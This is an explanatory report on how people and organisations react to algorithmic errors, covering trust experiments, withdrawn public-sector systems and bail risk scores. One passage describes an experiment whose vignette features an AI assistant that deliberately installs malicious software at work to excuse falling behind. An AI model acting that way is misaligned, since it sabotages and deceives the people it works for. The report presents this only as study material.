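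Three meta-analyses published in 2025 cover much more evidence. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, by Xin Qin and colleagues, pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants and measured preferences with *d*, the gap between average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation. People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of skin cancer diagnosis, where AI is at least as good as a doctor but people are reluctant to rely on it because they want personal treatment. It adds that a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal work while the applicants see it as very personal. On this account, a publicised error could turn people against an AI by making it look less capable than humans,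 but better accuracy alone wouldn't win over applicants who want a person to consider them.

The average preference for humans over AI is small and may be disappearing. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments and found an average of *d* = −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to a human would be more favourable than a random response to an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The gap was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) similarly found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI in data on over 119,000 people. These averages are poor evidence about how people react to errors, though, because they measure attitudes to AI in general and not how those attitudes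 change after an error.

### Errors by language models

Newer experiments test how people react to errors by chatbots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so they controlled how often it was right.

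In the third experiment, the model gave either good or bad advice on the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant had been very sure of. Among participants who learned the right answer after each conversation, 67% of those given good advice changed their minds on the fifth question, compared with 21% of those given bad advice. Among participants who never learned the right answers, 38% changed their minds after good advice and 48% after bad advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants therefore became more cautious only when they had clear evidence of errors.

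The selective labels problem hides many of an algorithm's mistakes from courts, banks and employers, so their staff may go on trusting a bad system for years.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers, and all participants learned the right answers. When the model had been right on all four earlier questions, it persuaded 90% of people on the fifth. When it had been right on only two, it persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, which don't differ significantly. People held the model's mistakes against it more than they did the humans', much as they did in 2015. But a model that had been wrong half the time still persuaded about as many people as a human who had always been right, so participants weren't abandoning the model for the human.

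The human advisers' weak explanations may account for some of this. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. A listener who hears a bad argument for a correct answer has little reason to credit the adviser for being right.

Other evidence suggests people can underreact to AI errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool draw diagrams and get 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. If the tool kept failing at the rate they had seen, the chance would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, so its value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. The comparison is rough, because participants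 had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could do it well. The researchers also expected people to penalize failures more on easy diagrams than on hard ones, but found no significant difference. The experiment offered no human alternative, so it can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a person.

A manager deciding whether to keep a system might also ask a chatbot for advice, which could favour one side. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight language models in 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks. All eight gave human experts higher average ratings, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. But when shown ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm and asked to bet on one, most models tended to pick the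 algorithm, even when its record was worse. In January 2026 the researchers repeated the tests on six newer models. The average gap in ratings had nearly vanished, the models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse, and they were much better at betting on the stronger forecaster. A manager would therefore get more useful advice by giving a current model both track records than by asking it whether to trust experts or algorithms.

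### Blame and outrage

The errors that lead to calls for withdrawal are often moral ones, such as discrimination, and people don't always judge machines more harshly for these. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites research in which people were more outraged by discrimination from humans than from AI. It also cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents, and others in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. One explanation is that people look for someone who could have acted differently, and for an algorithm that is usually the company behind it. People could therefore be less outraged at the algorithm but still very angry at the organisation, and withdrawing the system could be the organisation's fastest way to end that anger.

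People do seem more ready to generalise from one machine to others than from one person to others. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others on mistakes in government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans. Longoni's team called this algorithmic transference.

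In two experiments by Manoli and colleagues, participants read about an AI or human assistant who deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In one experiment, the assistant had no name, and the misconduct lowered participants' opinions of chatbot assistants or human assistants in general about equally. In the other, the assistant was called Ezal and participants judged a broader group, either all AIs or all humans. The AI's misconduct lowered their opinion of all AIs, but the human's did not lower their opinion of all humans. Since the asymmetry appeared in only one of the experiments, it probably depends on how broad the group is, and it is unsurprising that people don't condemn all humans because of one bad assistant.

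The blame can also fall on a person who works with AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a human adviser's error mostly reduced people's trust in the adviser, and people gave the AI little credit for helping to find and correct it. This complicates the claim that people forgive human errors. It also means that an AI can prevent mistakes without gaining supporters who would defend it against a proposal to withdraw it.

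### When losing trust is reasonable

A single error can be good evidence against an algorithm. Suppose an office thinks there is a 90% chance that its new model is sound, which would make it wrong in 10% of cases, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, which would make it wrong in 50%. Its staff are wrong in 20% of cases. Before seeing any results, the office should expect the model to be wrong in 14% of cases (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%), so it should use the model.

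Then the model gets its first case wrong. A faulty model is five times as likely as a sound one to do this, so the chance of a fault rises from 10% to about 36%, and the expected error rate rises to 24%. The office should now go back to its staff, at least until it has checked the model. But if the model makes one error in its first ten cases, the chance of a fault drops to about 0.3% and the expected error rate to roughly 10%, so giving up on the model then would be a mistake.

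So it matters how much of the record people have seen. Participants in the 2015 experiments saw 10 or 15 results, often next to the human's results on the same cases, so a surprising first error doesn't justify their choices. Someone who reads a news story about a wrongly rejected applicant knows of one error and nothing about the cases the system got right. That reader has good reason to want an investigation but too little information to choose between the system and its replacement.

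The kind of error also matters. A model that misreads a field on a form will misread it for every applicant, whereas one clerk's slip is little evidence about other clerks. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see language models as more predictable than humans, and so treat the models' past behaviour as a better guide to the future. That is sensible for repeated use of one model, and for different products that share the same data or code. It is less sensible to conclude that a hospital's scan reader is unreliable because a welfare office's fraud detector failed.

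People might also prefer a human because humans can learn. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues rated people above the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A fixed model can't improve unless someone updates it, so a person who starts out worse might eventually overtake it. This doesn't justify the choices in the first experiment, because participants got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts and so couldn't learn from them. Their average error was also about the same in the practice and paid rounds, at roughly 27 percentiles, though the two figures cover somewhat different groups. At work, people often don't find out how their decisions turned out, so they can't learn from them.

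### From individuals to organisations

Most of these experiments asked individuals to make a quick choice with little at stake. In the first experiment on algorithm aversion, people who bet on themselves gave up an average of 40 cents. A bank has more money at risk, more time and the staff to run a proper comparison, so it may be more careful. It can also repair a model or let staff adjust its output, which most of the experiments didn't allow. Zehnle and colleagues also found that effects are smaller in more realistic studies, so organisations may not behave as laboratory participants do.

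There is less evidence from working forecasters, and it mostly concerns whether they use algorithms at all. In their follow-up article, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom didn't use algorithms or gave them too little weight. They also cite a survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't forecast with algorithms. The firms that did made fewer errors. This fits with algorithm aversion, but better-run firms may be more likely both to buy such tools and to forecast well.

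Participants who saw both forecasters knew how often each had been wrong, but organisations rarely know how often their own staff are wrong. Managers with no bias against algorithms could therefore still make the wrong choice, because they have evidence only of the algorithm's errors.

Managers may also withdraw a system they believe is better than their staff, because customers are angry, a campaign is hurting the company's reputation or its lawyers are worried. Experiments on trust and blame help explain that public pressure, but they can't show that the managers themselves overreacted. Judging a particular withdrawal requires knowing what the organisation had found out about the replacement before it decided.

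## Do organisations that withdraw a system examine what replaces it?

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems that critics wanted to stop, 24 of which organisations had abandoned by the time of writing. It reports no organisation that measured how well the replacement would perform. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. The reasons for cancellation that it counted include no measurement of how well a replacement would perform.

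Neither collection can show how common withdrawals are. Johnson and colleagues picked cases with plenty of public documentation, and count a product as abandoned if a single customer dropped it. PredPol, which forecasts where crimes will happen, is on their list although dozens of American police departments used it and only some gave it up. In the other collection, 18 of the 61 entries are bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that public bodies apparently adopted before using the technology, so they had no system to replace.

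### How withdrawals come about

Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. In the first, discovery, outsiders learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh, for example, had experimented with a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before the public heard about it. In the second, diagnosis, critics test the system's outputs or request records of how officials chose it. In the third, dissemination, they spread their findings through the press, protests or social media.

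The owner's response opens a dialogue, which can begin badly. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the US, a vice-president of the charity accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation. In the decision phase, the owner repairs the system, leaves it unchanged or abandons it. The last phase, which Johnson and colleagues call death, covers what happens to the system and the people it affected after the owner abandons it.

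Organisations that built or used the abandoned systems chose to withdraw most of them. Courts and lawmakers forced the withdrawal of the rest, and the court cases often took years. Organisations that withdrew a system voluntarily seldom explained why in public. Those that did usually cited the harm it had caused, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts also influenced some of the decisions.

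Owners responded faster to criticism that went viral, and they withdrew consumer products sooner than systems that governments used on people who didn't know about them. The timing of a withdrawal therefore depends partly on how visible the system is, and visibility is a poor guide to how many people a system harms.

Redden and colleagues counted the factors behind each cancellation. Most systems had more than one.

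| Recorded factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
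| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

Officials' own concerns about bias are well down the list, although campaigners and journalists often raised the subject. Redden and colleagues define the most common factor, effectiveness, as whether a system does what its designers meant it to do, which is different from whether it does better than people. A tool can meet its designers' aims and still be worse than the people it replaced. It can also fall short of them and be better than the staff who worked without it, for example if its vendor promised to halve errors and it cut them by a tenth.

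Officials cancelled 31 of the 61 systems after they were already in use. Of those cancellations, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge. So the organisation was often under outside pressure when it decided, and the people applying it had investigated the algorithm and not the staff.

### Why so few comparisons appear

Some organisations may have tested their staff internally without publishing the results, as a welfare office might with its caseworkers. Both teams could have missed such tests because they relied largely on news reports, court documents and other public records, though Redden and colleagues also interviewed 23 people for 12 detailed case studies.

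An agency defending its algorithm has an obvious reason to publish any figures showing that its staff do worse. The shortage of such figures is therefore some evidence that few agencies had them. It is not strong evidence, because lawyers and press officers may not want to publicise the failings of the staff who are about to take over the work.

The researchers' aims may also have limited what they found. Johnson and colleagues wanted to help people contest harmful systems, and they treat abandonment as a way to question whether an algorithm should exist at all. Redden and colleagues suggest questions for officials who are considering a system, such as who helped design it and which groups it could harm. None of these questions is about how well people do the job now.

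There are a few partial exceptions. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and outside researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how a proposed algorithm would change people's care. The state had announced its plans in advance, and abandoned the algorithm before using it. Assessing an algorithm before it is used is sensible because the existing process is still running and its staff are still there. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent reviewers to assess PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and used their review in deciding not to adopt it.

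A more direct comparison came from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which decides former service members' claims for disability benefits. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a prediction tool that the VA expected to shorten decisions by three to five days and save $1.5 million in labour costs. The employee analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool instead delayed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

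The VA repackaged the tool with the same classifier and put it back into production. It withdrew the tool in July 2021 after concluding that the model probably didn't reduce waiting times, and removed the employee the same month. In September 2026 an appeals court revived his whistleblower case. The court ruled on jurisdiction and hasn't decided whether his allegations are true. If his figures are right, the VA had good reason to expect faster decisions without the tool. But he was measuring speed, and a faster process could still turn down more people who deserve benefits.

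### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic prevented pupils in England from sitting their A-levels, the exams on which universities base most of their offers. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, largely to keep each school's results in line with its earlier ones. Johnson and colleagues recount that, after protests, exam boards replaced the algorithm's grades with new ones based on the teachers' unadjusted assessments.

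Officials knew an unusual amount about this fallback. Teachers had already supplied a grade for every pupil, so the boards knew what the replacement would decide and didn't need to recruit anyone. Officials also knew its main weakness, because they had introduced the adjustment to stop generous estimates from raising grades nationally. When they removed the adjustment, top grades rose well above the previous year's level.

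It is much harder to say which set of grades was more accurate. Suppose a fifth of a school's pupils usually get an A. This year, teachers award As to 8 pupils in a class of 20, and the algorithm cuts this to the 4 whom the teachers ranked highest. If 6 pupils would have earned an A in the exam, the algorithm wrongly denies an A to 2 pupils and the teachers wrongly award As to 2 others. But nobody sat the exam, so the true number could just as well be 4 or 8. Bail courts at least learn what defendants do after release, but the exam boards had no exam results for any pupil.

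The two kinds of error also harm different people. A pupil whom the algorithm wrongly marks down may lose a university place and knows whom to blame. When a teacher gives an undeserved A, it mostly hurts other applicants for the same places, who may never find out. The algorithm's errors would therefore have produced more protests even if teachers had made just as many.

Higher grades don't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. Suppose one school usually gets 10% As and another gets 40%. If teachers' estimates add 10 percentage points at each, the gap stays at 30 points. If they add 15 points at the stronger school instead, the gap grows to 35. A brilliant pupil at a school that has never produced an A may gain a great deal from the switch, but the school's average would barely show it. A regulator could measure changes in these gaps by comparing each pupil's two grades, but it would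 not know which gap was closer to what the exams would have produced.

### Oregon's child-welfare tool

Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting an algorithm that helped staff screen calls about possible child abuse and neglect. In 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation into a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which had inspired Oregon's. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon then asked the department about racial bias. By Johnson and colleagues' count, the department decided to stop the pilot two weeks after the story.

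Bad news about Allegheny's tool was a reasonable cause for concern in Oregon, because the two tools had similar designs and purposes. But it did not measure how well Oregon's tool performed, let alone how well Oregon's call screeners did.

The department replaced the algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a procedure in which screeners work through a standard set of questions about each report. This is much closer to the category rules that Johnson and Zhang found in housing and school funding than to a professional's unaided judgment. Whether it is fairer than the algorithm depends on the questions and on how consistently staff answer them.

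Johnson and colleagues cite research on similar AI tools in which social workers who screened calls reduced disparities in the final outcomes by overriding the tools. That research compares staff who have the tool with the tool alone, so it doesn't show what happens when an organisation withdraws the tool and staff work without it.

The field experiment in *Better Together?* compared child-protection staff with and without an algorithm, and the staff who had it produced smaller disparities. Oregon couldn't assume the same result for a different tool and workforce, but a four-year pilot would have given it time to run a similar test by hiding the score in a random half of calls. Johnson and colleagues mention no such test.

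Even with that test, the department would have struggled to count some errors. If screeners dismiss a report, nobody visits the family, and officials may never learn of later harm to the child. A department can more easily measure how many families from each group it investigates and how often it finds a problem. If the new procedure cut investigations of Black families, that could mean fewer needless intrusions, more children left in danger, or both.

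### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam came closest to making the right comparison. Its Smart Check model used 15 pieces of information to flag welfare applications that might need further investigation, and an employee then checked the flagged applications. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that spent eight months testing the model, found in internal documents that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform human caseworkers.

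The last aim requires a human baseline, and the city had one. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated people more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, country of birth and nationality. It also chose cases for investigation better than staff did. The city made these claims about its own model before completing the pilot.

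To reduce the risk of bias, Amsterdam consulted experts, ran bias tests, added technical safeguards and asked for feedback from people its Smart Check model would affect, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The pilot's manager hoped the model would remove bias from the benefits system. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city revised the model after early tests revealed bias, but scrapped it when some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot.

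The withdrawal left caseworkers choosing whom to investigate, and the city's own earlier analysis had found that they treated most groups less equally than the model did. This doesn't prove that the withdrawal was a mistake. Models often do worse on live cases than in tests, and the advantage the city had measured may have disappeared in the pilot. The earlier analysis also had a selective labels problem, because the city had investigation results only for the applicants it had investigated.

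The city couldn't tell from the model's pilot results whether applicants would be better off with caseworkers. As in the invented hiring example, returning to caseworkers could narrow the gap between women and men but subject more of both to needless investigations. To find out, the city needed the caseworkers' error rates on similar applications.

A city may still prefer to drop a biased model that makes fewer errors than its staff. Residents may object more to a bias that their government has knowingly built into software, and the city can't claim to be unaware of a bias it has measured. But the same reasoning gives it a duty to act on what it learned about its caseworkers. If its analysis of existing practice was right, scrapping Smart Check didn't solve the problem it found in their work, and the comparison gave the city a good starting point for training staff or changing how they choose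 cases.

### When the human process no longer exists

Amsterdam still had caseworkers to go back to, but the National Eating Disorders Association had fired its hotline staff shortly before activists publicised harmful advice from its chatbot, Tessa. Switching Tessa off stopped that advice but didn't restore access to the hotline staff.

An organisation that keeps some staff can still lack the capacity to replace a system. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than algorithms that other processes depended on. When American courts struck down algorithms that assessed people for care at home, officials scrambled to create a new process and train human assessors. The researchers recommend that system owners plan and budget for a back-up before they need one.

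Staff shortages can change the error rate as well as the wait. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week and has 35 staff, each of whom can decide 30 claims a week with a tool or 20 without it. Together they can handle 1,050 claims a week with the tool but only 700 without it, so if the office withdraws the tool, the queue grows by 300 a week and passes 15,000 within a year. The office can avoid this by telling staff to work 50% faster, but then a study of their accuracy at 20 claims a week no longer covers the pace they are working at. The office needs to measure their accuracy at the faster pace.

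The VA faces this problem on a large scale. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the VA paid over $195 billion in compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in the 2025 fiscal year. GAO also reports that a 2022 law called on the VA to adopt automated tools that support decisions. FedScoop reported from a hearing in July 2026 that about 600,000 claims were pending, 80% of them in the evidence-gathering stage. An official told Congress that a trained employee decides every claim. A congresswoman replied that she was concerned about staffing, citing cuts of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025.

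The tools now in dispute are different from the one the VA withdrew in 2021. Government Executive (2026) reports that critics in Congress linked growing reliance on automated decision support to falling accuracy. A VA official answered that if the tool misses some of a veteran's records, the person deciding the claim can find them. That is possible in principle, but it takes time. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports a concern that overloaded staff have an incentive to click approve on whatever the AI produces.

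If staff do this, the VA is already getting something close to the tool's decisions under a person's name. Withdrawing the tool would force those staff to do the work themselves, with fewer colleagues than before. They might catch errors they now approve, or make more of their own because they are rushed. GAO also found gaps in how the VA manages training for its claims processors, so the VA shouldn't assume they would do the work well.

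The evidence that errors are rising is weak. It came partly from a congresswoman, who was relaying the impression of people who help veterans in her district with their claims. They also told her that decisions were getting faster. Even a proven rise in errors wouldn't show whether the tools, the staff cuts or the pressure to clear the backlog had caused it. The VA could find out more by having experienced examiners decide a random sample of claims without the tool, both at a normal pace and at the pace needed to clear the backlog, and having others review the results.

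Some officials no longer expect to have enough people to check AI. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture who said of human review, "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was speaking about IT and security work, not decisions about benefits, and he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans involved. Still, an agency that can't afford staff to review an algorithm's output can hardly afford to replace the algorithm with people.

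### Getting expertise back

An organisation with enough staff may still lack expertise, because new recruits may not know what their predecessors knew. Staff who stay can also get out of practice at a task, a problem researchers have studied among doctors.

The carmaker Ford had a similar problem in engineering. Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, reports that the company had believed it could bring in AI and still make a high-quality product. According to a Ford vice-president, experienced workers left before anyone had transferred their knowledge into the systems meant to replace them. The automated tools then amplified weak information instead of catching design flaws.

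Ford kept its AI and relied on human expertise to repair it, although headlines presented this as a return to humans. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, describes how veterans hired over three years trained junior staff, ran compulsory design reviews and reprogrammed the tools. Some of the veterans had worked for Ford before and others came from its suppliers. The company also uses an AI vision system to check assembly work in 33 plants.

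Within a year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. It had changed its staff, reviews and tools at the same time, so it's unclear from the ranking how much the engineers contributed. Ford still expected recalls to cost it more than $1 billion in 2026.

The case suggests that an organisation can recover lost expertise if the experts are still around and it can pay them. A large carmaker could recruit from its suppliers. A state benefits office may have no similar pool of people who know its rules, and a charity may have no money to rehire. Three years would also be a long time for claimants to wait. An organisation that wants to be able to go back to human decisions would do better to keep some experienced staff and have them regularly decide cases without the system. This would cost money every year, but it would also provide an up-to-date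 human baseline.

### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Withdrawing a system doesn't undo its past decisions. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where a system had been in use, its owner did not reconsider those decisions. As far as they could tell, employers did not rescreen rejected CVs and child-welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. England's pupils were unusual in getting new grades. In Idaho, a legal settlement likewise restored the original care budgets of people whose benefits an algorithm had cut.

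The employer in the earlier example wrongly rejected 900 suitable applicants with its model, and going back to human screeners would not help them. Suppose its staff reread all the rejected files and recognised two-thirds of the 900 as suitable. That would correct 600 wrong rejections, though it would take time and let through some unsuitable applicants. If the employer then hired some of the people it had first rejected, it would also learn how they performed, which it could not do if it left the old decisions in place.

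Few owners paid compensation. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had severely cut, while hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. Someone harmed by the old system may therefore benefit little from its withdrawal, even if the replacement is much better.

The software often survives as well. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and dropped "predictive policing" from its slogan. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired intellectual property from Geolitica and was still maintaining versions of the algorithms when Johnson and colleagues wrote. Vendors also have limited reason to fix a product that one customer has rejected. Arkansas paid its whole settlement, and interRAI,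 which had developed the algorithm, could go on supplying it elsewhere.

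## What happened in bail, sentencing and parole when risk scores were used, overridden or dropped?

American criminal courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to compare judges who see a score with judges who don't, and with the score alone. Most of the effects they have found are small. Nobody appears to have published a study of what happened to defendants after a court stopped using a score.

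### The dispute over COMPAS

The most famous criticism of a risk score, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, did not compare the score with judges. Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters then searched criminal records for new offences within two years and counted a medium or high score as a prediction that someone would reoffend.

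| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The last row shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, though the first two rows look like plain evidence of bias against Black defendants. Both patterns can occur together when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. In these data, the rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

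Suppose a tool gives people either a high or a low risk score. In each of two racial groups, 60% of people with the high score reoffend, and 30% of people with the low score do. In group A, 60 of 100 people get the high score. Of the 52 people in that group who don't reoffend, 24 had the high score, so the false positive rate is 46%. In group B, only 30 of 100 people get the high score. Of the 61 who don't reoffend, 12 had the high score, so the false positive rate is 20%. Although each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the high score if they are in group A.

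Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, that no tool can satisfy both standards of fairness except in highly unusual circumstances, such as when the groups reoffend at the same rate. A judge would face the same problem. If a judge's warnings were equally reliable for both groups, the judge would flag harmless people more often in the group with the higher recorded rate of reoffending. ProPublica's figures therefore couldn't show whether Broward County's defendants would have been better off with judges alone.

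The recorded rates may be biased because they count arrests and charges. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often even if they behave like everyone else.

ProPublica also made a mistake in building its dataset that raised the two-year reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This distorted the last row of the table but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap that made the story famous remains after the correction.

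### Untrained people against COMPAS

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial risk score, with 400 people recruited online rather than with judges. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. This result is the basis for the common claim that a commercial risk score does no better than random people on the internet.

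The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had described the risk score as using 137 inputs, when most of those are facts about a person's needs that play no part in the prediction. The company had an interest in the argument. But if it is right, the result is less surprising, because the participants were competing with a fairly simple formula and were given some of the most useful facts.

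A more serious objection is that the test gave participants advantages that judges seldom have. They learned the correct answer after every prediction, so they could improve. Each description contained only five facts, all relevant. About half of the defendants reoffended, so a participant who started out expecting roughly even odds was already close to the actual rate.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, changed these conditions one at a time, with 645 participants and four sets of records. Under conditions like the original ones, they got nearly the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked participants to predict arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants had. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants who received feedback 83%, and participants without feedback 60%. Participants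 overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these arrests were.

Someone who predicted that nobody would be violent would also have been right about 89% of the time, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. In one test, participants who received no feedback read descriptions with ten extra facts about matters such as work and drug use. The half of the defendants they ranked riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with about 50% for a half picked at random. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, a widely used risk score, and 80% for the researchers' own model. The gap was much smaller with records from another state, where the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model.

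The extra facts hardly helped the participants, but they helped the researchers' model rank people. This suggests that people can compete with a formula when age and the number of past offences are nearly all they need to know, but fall behind when they have more to weigh.

Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi side with the later work and think the original participants probably did well because they got immediate feedback. Neither experiment tested judges, whose performance has to be studied in actual courts. Judges have seen many more defendants than online volunteers have, but they don't learn how most of them turned out. They also have to pick the useful facts out of police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court.

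### Judges who overrode the score

The strongest field evidence in favour of a risk score comes from a bail study by Angelova and colleagues. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A locally developed tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining.

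The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, using the near-random assignment of cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than random selection would have.

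Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. If so, the defendants whom judges jailed would have committed misconduct less often than those they released. The 14.7% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so judges as a group may have done slightly better than chance. Even then, a city that jails 17% of its defendants to prevent misconduct should expect a much clearer difference between the two groups.

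The finding that most judges did worse than the tool holds up better. At least 87% still did worse when the researchers extended the trend across judges only as far as the most lenient real one and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% did worse, so greater concern about serious crime does not by itself explain the result. Angelova and colleagues keep the 90% figure in the version published in *The Review of Economic Studies*.

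The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to be how they used information the tool didn't have. For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to a pretrial officer's warning about aggravating factors, which predicted more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

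About a third of all judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the tool did among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the tool were more likely than other judges to be fairer than it too.

A court that wanted to let only its better judges override the tool would struggle to identify them, because the estimates for individual judges are imprecise. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict who was good. The only characteristic that did was a past career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A judge's record in the first half of the period predicted the second half fairly well, so a court with enough cases could use its own data to help identify its better judges.

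All of these judges had seen the score, however, so the study supports restricting overrides or automating the decision, but it isn't evidence for or against withdrawing the tool. The judges did pay some attention to the tool, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Withdrawing the tool would remove some of that influence, but the study doesn't show whether the judges' decisions would get worse.

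### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared judges' decisions with and without scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Many American courts use this tool, which calculates risk from a person's age and criminal history. At a first hearing, the judge either set cash bail or released the defendant on a signature, with nothing to pay in advance. In a random half of the 1,891 cases, the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation.

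The recommendation had little effect. The judge agreed with it in 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 75% after seeing it. The share of defendants who got cash bail went from 25.2% to 25.6%. The researchers counted mistakes separately for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and found no significant improvement in any of them, overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants. These results are interim, but the estimates are precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

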